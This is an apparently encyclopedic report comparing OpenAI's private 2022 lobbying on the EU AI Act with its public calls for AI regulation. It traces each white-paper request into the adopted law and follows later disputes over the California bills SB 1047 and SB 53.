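# OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act and its public calls for regulation

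## What OpenAI said in public and what TIME reported

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. ChatGPT's release between those dates set off a long argument about how the law should treat software that people can use for almost anything. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to regulate AI and made a similar case on a tour of world capitals. In 2022 the company had privately asked EU officials to keep its products out of the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries the strictest duties short of a ban. TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo revealed those requests on 20 June 2023 in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

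### Sorting AI by its intended use

Under the Act, a company's duties depend on what its AI system is for. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes four levels of risk. The law bans a few uses, such as social scoring, as unacceptable risks. High-risk uses are legal but subject to requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, and the system must pass a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the requirements) before anyone sells or uses it. Limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. The rest carry no specific duties.

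Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk. The draft entry on hiring, which OpenAI quoted in its comments to the EU, covered systems "intended to be used for recruitment or selection of natural persons". Classification therefore depends on a system's intended use. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows what the software is for, so it knows which duties apply.

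GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was selling in 2022, had no specific purpose. Customers accessed it over the internet and built their own products on it, so the same model could translate a menu or sort job applications. As Gstrein and colleagues point out, general-purpose AI like this does not fit easily into any of the Act's four risk levels, because it is not tied to a particular use.

Lawmakers could have classed such a model as high-risk because someone might use it for a high-risk purpose, though this would also have burdened many harmless uses. Or they could have put the duties only on whoever turned the model into a hiring tool. Microsoft and Google wanted the second option, Perrigo reports, though the companies it would burden are often smaller than the ones that build the models. In October 2022 the US government sided with the suppliers, arguing in an informal paper that a supplier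 may see little of how customers use its system and so may be unable to manage the risks of each use. The digital policy group Open Future covered that paper in *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). During 2023, thinking in the European Parliament favoured giving developers duties too. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members, who described the aim as covering the whole chain from developer to user. Developers would test and document a model early, whatever its final application, and could catch problems such as language bias before anyone built on it.

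### Three institutions, several drafts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal for an EU law. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament then amend it separately. In the Council, the country holding the rotating six-month presidency circulates compromise texts. In Parliament, committees work on the proposal before the full chamber votes on a position. Negotiators for all three institutions then meet in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a single text, which becomes law only if Parliament and the Council both adopt it.

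For most of 2022 and 2023, several versions of the AI Act were under discussion. OpenAI responded to a Parliament committee report of 20 April 2022 and a French presidency text of 15 June, and welcomed part of a Czech presidency text of 15 July. Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a political deal in the trilogues on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Gstrein and colleagues count general-purpose AI among the most controversial points in the trilogues. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The member states approved it on 21 May, and the EU published the law on 12 July 2024.

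### The private exchanges

OpenAI first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the month the French presidency proposed its articles on general-purpose AI. Three of its staff attended. According to the Commission's official record, which Perrigo quotes, they wanted the Commission to clarify the risk framework, asked how they could help, and were "worried that more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk".

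In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act. The company asked for narrower wording in several high-risk provisions and for permission to make safety updates without a new assessment. The paper names GPT-3, the image generator DALL·E and the code generator Codex, but not ChatGPT, which had not yet been released.

OpenAI told TIME that it provided the comments in the white paper in September 2022, and the drafts they address date from the spring and summer of that year. The white paper carries a Commission reference stamp of 11 May 2023, five days before Altman appeared in the Senate, but that is presumably the day an official registered the file.

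OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators, who had been working on the Commission's proposal for a year and a half. Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of ChatGPT.

At the second meeting in the records, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI's staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. One of them told officials that "learning by operating", meaning releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it, "is of great importance". The company also said it could instruct the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo adds that researchers had already shown that the right prompts could bypass ChatGPT's filters.

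### Altman in Washington

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), called regulation of AI "essential" and suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records a more specific answer he gave when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild, and audits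 by independent experts to check that models met those standards.

When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license such a vast field, Altman answered that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold for requiring a licence would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities. Pressed for examples, he offered a model that could help create novel biological agents and one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs".

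That second example makes the exemption for current models less clear than it sounded. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. He acknowledged that he was improvising, but he still had not defined the threshold at the centre of his proposal.

He did accept some rules for the AI that existed then. He agreed that generated images should be labeled, that people should know when they are talking to an AI, and that independent auditors should check companies' claims about their models. He also asked that the burden of regulation fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, rather than on start-ups and open-source projects.

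These proposals had little in common with the European draft. Altman wanted to license models according to what they could do, while the EU draft imposed duties according to how AI was used. Among the witnesses, Montgomery supported the EU's design, saying the conception of the AI Act was very consistent with IBM's own approach, and opposed a new agency. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Near the end, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that many industries say they favour rules, "but not those rules", though he added that the witnesses' willingness seemed genuine.

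Six days later, Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, put the exemption in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority to inspect and audit the most powerful future systems. It argued against "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below "a significant capability threshold", and described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies.

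### "Cease operating"

After a panel at University College London on 24 May, Altman talked to reporters about the AI Act. Perrigo was among them and published the exchange that day as *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023). "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," Altman said, adding that OpenAI would try but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He objected to the high-risk category, which, as then worded, might have included ChatGPT and GPT-4. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said that the details mattered. He also told Reuters that the draft "would be over-regulating" but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) quotes his suggestion that lawmakers could change the definition of general-purpose AI.

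At least one news report had dropped the condition within two days. Malay Mail (2023) carried an AFP report that OpenAI might leave if the EU "pushed ahead with" the Act, which turned a statement about compliance into an ultimatum over the law itself.

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the internal market, treated Altman's comment about leaving the EU as a threat. On 25 May he tweeted that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" and, according to the Associated Press, linked to a Financial Times article quoting Altman. He told Reuters that the EU's rules existed for the security and well-being of its citizens and that "this cannot be bargained". Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the drafting in the European Parliament, said that he did not expect the act to be diluted and invited Altman to voice his concerns, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI CEO's threat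 to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*. The same story cited two sources who said that Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels.

On 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave". He withdrew his warning but not his criticism of the draft. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn. That is fair to the change in tone, but a company can have no plans to leave and still expect to leave if it cannot obey the law.

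### What the documents show

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June, and TIME published Perrigo's report six days later. He had obtained the documents from the Commission through freedom of information requests. TIME also published the white paper in full, and the article quotes the Commission's records of the June 2022 and March 2023 meetings.

Those papers show that OpenAI worried about the high-risk category from its first meeting onwards, and they contain the changes it requested, in its own words. The account of how officials took the first meeting has a weaker basis, because it comes from one anonymous Commission source. Perrigo writes that the source had direct knowledge of the contacts but lacked authority to speak publicly. The source said officials came away thinking that OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared "overregulation" that could hurt innovation.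 According to the source, OpenAI's staff said they knew the risks and were doing all they could about them, but never explicitly asked for lighter rules on the strength of those efforts. "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like," the source said.

The complaint refers to June 2022. Three months later, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper with replacement wording for several provisions, which Perrigo reads as its way of supplying what had been missing. Quoted without its date, the complaint suggests that OpenAI only ever objected, which the white paper contradicts.

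Retellings of the TIME story often leave out the order of events. OpenAI's white paper came two months before ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, although TIME's summary says OpenAI lobbied to weaken the law "even as" it publicly called for stronger guardrails. OpenAI's calls for regulation and its criticism of the law did overlap in May 2023, when Altman asked for licences in Washington and criticised the high-risk category in London, both times in front of reporters.

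Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text" of the law. He meant the version that Parliament approved on 14 June, which was its opening position for talks with the Council. The same sentence mentions a further round of negotiations, but "final text" is the phrase people remembered. OpenAI had addressed the white paper to the Commission and the Council, so a match between its requests and Parliament's wording is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced that wording. Parliament's position also contained a separate set of duties for "foundation models", its term for large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Gstrein and colleagues note that the law published in July 2024 no longer included that category and referred only to general-purpose AI.

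## What the white paper asked for and what became of each request

OpenAI made five requests in its September 2022 white paper, and Perrigo's article covers four of them. In the fifth, OpenAI asked for a quick way to add uses to the high-risk list as well as remove them, and the additions could have widened the law. The table compares all five requests with Parliament's June 2023 position and with Regulation 2024/1689, the law the EU adopted a year later.

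| OpenAI's request | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that assess and mitigate misuse | No such exemption; separate duties for foundation models | No such exemption; separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Drop the high-risk entry on human-seeming text and deepfakes | Entry gone | Entry gone; providers must mark AI-generated content |
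| Require no new conformity assessment after safety updates | Exception only for changes planned in advance | Exception only for changes planned in advance |
| Narrow the hiring and education entries | Most entries kept; providers could argue that a system posed no significant risk | Entries kept; exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions |
| Make it quick to add and remove high-risk uses | Commission may do both | Commission may do both, within limits |

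### Misuse of general-purpose systems

The French presidency's draft of June 2022 extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Article 4c.1 exempted any provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions for its system. Article 4c.2 withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

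OpenAI thought it would qualify under the first paragraph of Article 4c but might lose the exemption under the second. Studying how people could misuse a model gives a company reasons to expect misuse that it would not have if it never looked. OpenAI wanted to delete Article 4c.2 and exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures".

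The objection is a good one, because a rule that depends on what a company knows gives it a reason not to find out. But OpenAI's replacement did more than remove that incentive. A provider that knew some customers were screening job applicants with its model could have stayed exempt if it had done its assessments and taken reasonable measures, and the proposed wording did not say who would judge what was reasonable. As reassurance, OpenAI pointed to its own practice of turning away customers who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, though it might accept one who used it to suggest text for a job posting. It could enforce this because customers reached the model through OpenAI's own interface, where it could review sign-ups and stop repeat abusers.

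The Council, one of the two institutions that received the white paper, did not take the advice. Its position of 6 December 2022 kept the clause, so a provider still had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith and still lost the exemption if it had sufficient reasons to expect misuse. The Council did postpone the practical effect by leaving the Commission to work out which requirements should apply to general-purpose AI. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, put the delay at a year and a half or more.

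Article 4c disappeared because lawmakers replaced the scheme around it. Parliament's Article 28b put duties directly on developers of foundation models, and Chapter V of the adopted law does the same for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and mitigate "systemic risks". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training computation exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. OpenAI had offered regular assessment and mitigation in exchange for an exemption, but the law requires something similar from these developers without exempting them.

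OpenAI got more of what it wanted on who carries the high-risk duties. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on those duties. The original developer must help, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps that exception, which closely resembles Article 4c.1 without Article 4c.2. However, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidance, a provider cannot use a disclaimer to escape the high-risk category if customers are realistically going to use its system for high-risk purposes, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*.

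### Human-seeming text and deepfakes

The Parliament committee report of April 2022 proposed adding item 1.8.a to Annex III, covering systems that generate text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", and audio or video that convincingly imitates real people. OpenAI objected that GPT-3 and DALL·E could in theory produce such content, so the item might make both "inherently high-risk" whatever people used them for. It asked lawmakers to drop the item and rely on Article 52, which required disclosure of AI-generated content, amending that article if necessary. Providers could then watermark their output, or remain able to confirm whether content came from their system.

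OpenAI also wrote that, with its safeguards, users would know they were dealing with an AI. That answers only part of the concern, because someone who later reads GPT-3's text on a website may not know where it came from.

Parliament left the entry out in June 2023, and the adopted law also omits it. Its replacement is stricter than draft Article 52, which OpenAI had wanted to rely on. Under Article 50 of the final law, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way so that others can detect it. OpenAI had itself suggested watermarking, but a private means of checking is no longer enough. Google and Microsoft lost more on this point. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes papers in which Microsoft wanted the transparency duties to cover only "image, audio and video", and Google only "deep fakes". Either limit would have excluded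 text written by chatbots.

### Safety updates

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". The draft defined this as a change that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. OpenAI worried that reassessment would delay urgent fixes, such as the updates a provider has to make when new social movements change what counts as hate speech.

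The white paper asked for an exception for changes made to improve safety or reduce risk, as long as the provider did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider later had reason to expect such harm, it would have to reverse the change and pass a new assessment before bringing it back.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might never need a conformity assessment, though it or its customers might build applications that did. The delay at stake was probably also shorter than TIME's article suggests, because the Act lets providers do the assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, including hiring and education. The article describes a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials.

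Neither Parliament's text nor the final law included a safety exception. Parliament's text excluded changes that the provider had foreseen or planned in its initial risk assessment, and the final law excludes those foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. A company can therefore describe regular filter updates in advance and make them freely, but it cannot do this for unexpected flaws, which most need a fast fix.

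### Hiring and education

OpenAI accepted that a system should count as high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or serves as a primary input to them, but it objected to wording that could also cover less consequential uses. The draft entry on recruitment included "advertising vacancies", and one OpenAI customer used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. The education entry covered "assessing students", which might include helping a teacher write exam questions. OpenAI argued that in both cases a person reviewed the text and made the important decisions.

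OpenAI's proposed wording would have limited the recruitment entry to systems intended to make decisions about a person's suitability for a job, including screening applications and evaluating candidates. The education entries would have covered decisions about admission and the evaluation of performance. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on uses with "a material impact" on someone's opportunities.

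Lawmakers did not use that wording. The Council and Parliament both changed "advertising vacancies" to placing targeted job advertisements. The adopted entry, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, also covers systems that "analyse and filter job applications" and "evaluate candidates". On a plain reading, it no longer covers writing a job description. The education list grew from two entries to four, adding systems that assess what level of education a person should receive and systems that detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

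Most of what OpenAI wanted came through a general exemption instead. In Parliament's version, a provider that believed its system posed no significant risk could notify the authorities and, unless they objected, avoid the high-risk duties. The final rule, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of four conditions:

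- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that drafts exam questions for a teacher to edit could plausibly qualify under the last of these, if the education entries cover it at all. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system, and give the authorities the documentation if they ask.

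The test exempts fewer systems than OpenAI's "primary input" wording would have. A score that a recruiter weighs alongside an interview may materially influence a decision without being the primary input to it. In the European Commission's example of a firm that uses AI to process apprenticeship applications, potentially by screening CVs or producing shortlists, none of the exemptions apply.

### Adding and removing high-risk uses

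The 2021 proposal allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the Council can block. In July 2022 the Czech presidency proposed letting the Commission delete uses the same way. OpenAI welcomed this and also sided with others who wanted quick additions, because "currently unknown high risk use cases will continue to emerge". It offered no wording of its own.

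Parliament's text and the adopted law both let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list and remove them. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the areas that Annex III already names, such as employment and education. An unforeseen danger in another area would need new legislation, and the AI Act itself took more than three years to pass. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it will not reduce overall protection. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the amended rules, a delegated act takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

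### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties, which take up most of the white paper, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

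Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

### Did OpenAI cause any of this?

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told Perrigo "They got what they asked for" after reading the white paper. The article links her remark to the entry on human-seeming text. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said the exemption added to the hiring and education rules "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Both were right about Parliament's June 2023 text, but the match doesn't prove that OpenAI's requests caused the result. Lawmakers might have written the same text anyway, or because someone else asked for it.

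A match between a request and the final law is better evidence of influence when the request is unusual. OpenAI's most distinctive proposals were the three-part test for general-purpose providers, the safety-update exception with its duty to reverse harmful changes, and the rewritten entries on hiring and education. None of them became law. The requests that were met were ones many others were also making, and on the power to delete high-risk uses, OpenAI was endorsing text that already existed.

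Google made the central argument two months before OpenAI. In a July 2022 paper to the Commission, quoted by Schyns, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency that autumn that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations, led by the software lobby BSA (2022), urged the EU to reject the general-purpose proposals. OpenAI asked for less, accepting the basic structure of Article 4c but trying to change the conditions. In an October paper covered by Open Future, the US government called risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers "very burdensome".

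Some members of Parliament already agreed. Amendments were due in June 2022, three months before the white paper. Schyns describes amendments from right-of-centre groups under which only a company that adapted a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose would face the full high-risk rules. The Greens and the Left wanted any system of indeterminate use to count as high-risk.

The white paper did not settle the question of generated text either. In March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent it, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, more than in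 any other month of 2023 up to October. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had four each, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. Parliament then moved to the lighter duties for foundation models, and OpenAI told TIME it supported the change.

*Byte by byte* treats that sequence as a sign that the lobbying worked. The timing fits, but it is better evidence of the industry's influence than of OpenAI's. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, and 185 of them were with companies and trade associations, including seven with OpenAI. The figures are incomplete because most members did not have to report meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to. Corporate Europe Observatory also campaigns against corporate lobbying and interprets ambiguous evidence in line with that position. The company papers it obtained from the Swedish government are more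 useful than its meeting counts because they show what each company asked for.

Microsoft is a stronger candidate than OpenAI for influence over the final exemption from high-risk status. Parliament's version required companies to notify the authorities if they thought their system was not high-risk. Microsoft wanted companies to assess their systems internally and show the assessment to the authorities only on request. During the final negotiations the Commission proposed a filter based on self-assessment, and negotiators agreed to it in principle in late October 2023, despite a critical opinion from Parliament's own lawyers. The adopted Article 6 follows Microsoft's approach but adds a registration duty. The Commission may have had its own reasons for proposing the filter, such as sparing regulators from having to handle many notifications.

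European governments had their own motives for resisting rules on the models themselves. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up founded in 2023, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments wanted less regulation than OpenAI, which had backed a separate category for these models. Although they had votes in the Council, the deal reached in December 2023 still included binding duties for general-purpose models.

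## Whether OpenAI's public and private positions conflicted

OpenAI had little visible effect on the AI Act, but that doesn't settle whether it told officials one thing and the public another. Critics and defenders agree on most of the facts but disagree about what Altman meant when he called for regulation.

### The case that OpenAI contradicted itself

Critics argued that OpenAI supported regulation in general but resisted it whenever it took the form of specific rules. In the white paper, OpenAI said it required customers to follow its usage policies, monitored and audited their applications, and gave extra scrutiny to uses in fields such as law, medicine and finance. It called this approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was in effect saying "trust us to self-regulate", but refused when someone answered "let's take you at your word and set that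 as a regulatory floor". A company that already takes such precautions should lose little if the law requires them, and its less careful competitors would have to catch up. Refusing therefore looks like a wish to remain free to drop the precautions.

Leufer was partly right about the white paper. OpenAI's proposed exemption for general-purpose providers did make assessing and mitigating misuse a legal condition, but it did not assign anyone outside the company to check that this was done.

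### The case that it did not

In its defence, OpenAI told TIME that it had written "at the request of policymakers in the E.U.", describing how it deployed systems like GPT-3 and commenting on the draft from that experience. It added that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities and adoption. The request explains why OpenAI wrote to officials, but it has no bearing on whether what it wrote matched what it said publicly.

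The white paper itself is stronger evidence that OpenAI's public and private positions were consistent. In it, OpenAI told officials that realising the benefits of advanced AI "requires oversight and governance of AI beyond industry alone", and that it expected the Act to be "a key mechanism" for making AI tools safe. The private document therefore contained the same general support for regulation as the speeches. OpenAI also worded its objections mildly, worrying that certain clauses "may inadvertently" cover all its systems and offering "an example of possible language" as a fix.

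More important, Altman's public proposals concerned models more capable than GPT-3. In their May 2023 post on superintelligence, he, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that governments run a joint project for the leading developers, or that everyone agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to deal with existential risk, leaving individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. They wanted to exempt weaker models and warned against "water[ing] down" the focus on future systems by applying similar standards to today's. The post made clear to the public that OpenAI did not want heavy duties on models like GPT-3.

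### Where the two readings part

OpenAI's white paper and Senate testimony dealt mostly with different models and different duties. OpenAI could consistently want licences for future models while resisting use-based duties for GPT-3.

But the line between present and future models moved as OpenAI released new ones. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by May 2023, when Altman objected in London to a high-risk category that might include it. OpenAI had not said where the threshold for regulation should be, and a threshold above whatever a company currently sells does not restrict that company. The defence therefore depends on a prediction that OpenAI would support binding rules for its models as they became more capable.

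OpenAI's public statements on audits were hard to reconcile even with each other. In his Senate testimony, Altman accepted independent audits. Six days later, OpenAI's superintelligence post listed audits among the burdens that weaker models should be exempt from. Altman may have meant lighter audits when he testified, but he didn't say so.

The eight months between the white paper and the testimony explain less than OpenAI's statement to TIME implies. ChatGPT's success could have changed the company's mind about regulation, but it evidently did not change its position on the high-risk category, because Altman was still making the 2022 objection in May 2023. The gap better explains OpenAI's support for separate duties for foundation models, a category that did not exist in the drafts it had commented on.

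Even compatible positions can mislead an audience that hears only one of them. OpenAI did not publish the white paper, so the senators who heard Altman ask for regulation had no easy way to learn that his company had asked EU officials for narrower rules. However, he told the senators that the licences he proposed were not meant for current models, and eight days later he told reporters he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. OpenAI's opposition was therefore public before TIME's story, but the specific changes it had requested were not.

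OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that AI developers have "a responsibility to be clear about" their policy positions and how they advocate for them. By that standard, it should have published the white paper in 2022. Lack of openness is a less serious charge than hypocrisy, but the evidence for it is stronger.

### Opposition to SB 1047

The first good test of the prediction was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models. It would have required developers to publish a safety and security protocol, allowed the state attorney general to act against them, and protected whistleblowers. The bill was much closer to Altman's Senate proposals than the EU's use-based draft was, though it did not create a licence.

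OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle. It said that state regulators would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would weaken the United States against China. Kwon also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

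The preference for federal rules is reasonable. The problem is that the federal alternative Kwon offered consisted of voluntary commitments, an executive order, and bills to support the US AI Safety Institute, research resources and AI education. He also suggested that states concentrate on issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. Two years earlier, OpenAI had tried to narrow the EU AI Act's entry on hiring and remove the one on deepfakes.

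Two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, writing of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate" because they would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause catastrophic harm. Like Leufer, they pointed out that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific objections, asked for changes and then judged the bill likely to do more good than harm.

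They also compared Kwon's warning of an exodus with the EU episode, where they said an exodus "didn't happen". The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, who had said OpenAI would leave Europe only if it could not comply. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred the outlet to Kwon's letter.

Saunders and Kokotajlo were not neutral, since they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company. But around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's stance was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

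### Preemption and the letter on SB 53

A company that opposes a state law because it wants a federal one should ask for the federal one. OpenAI had an opportunity to do so in March 2025, when the Trump administration invited proposals for a national AI plan. Chris Lehane (2025), who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, proposed that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participants would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He named SB 1047 as an example of a law to preempt. He also complained that some state bills were "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI".

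Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress can override state laws, so OpenAI still needed some federal legislation, although Fortune (2025) described the company as no longer wanting any. Lehane did not request a federal law that would bind OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2025 statements are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with its 2023 defence. Altman had told senators in 2023 that the licences he proposed were for models approaching artificial general intelligence. In OpenAI's 2025 submission, Lehane wrote that the American AI sector was approaching artificial general intelligence, but asked for a voluntary scheme. Altman went further at a Senate hearing in May 2025, saying that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press. Two years earlier he had proposed tests that a model must pass before release.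 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a changed political mood.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53. As enacted that September, it requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill codified the companies' voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field", which is the same idea as Leufer's regulatory floor.

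In a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI proposed that the state treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter does not name SB 53, though the bill was then before the legislature. The proposal would have spared companies some duplication, but signing alone would have counted as compliance, and California could not have enforced the commitments a company had made to the EU or the federal agency.

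OpenAI's decision to sign the EU code counts in its favour. The code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI was the first US AI company to announce that it would sign. OpenAI had earlier talked of leaving Europe, but it now accepted detailed rules for its most capable models there. This was a limited concession, because the Act's duties applied to OpenAI whether or not it signed. OpenAI also remained critical of the EU's approach to regulating AI, which it had publicly urged the EU to "reset and rethink" in its "EU Economic Blueprint", quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*.

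### Brockman's political money

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections). Fortune (2025) reported that the group had $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. By April 2026 Brockman and his wife Anna had each given it $12.5 million, according to Sludge (2026).

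Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. It spent $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, and he lost. Fortune (2026) reported that groups on the other side, including one that Anthropic funded, spent $19 million supporting him. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. OpenAI had taken the same position on SB 1047.

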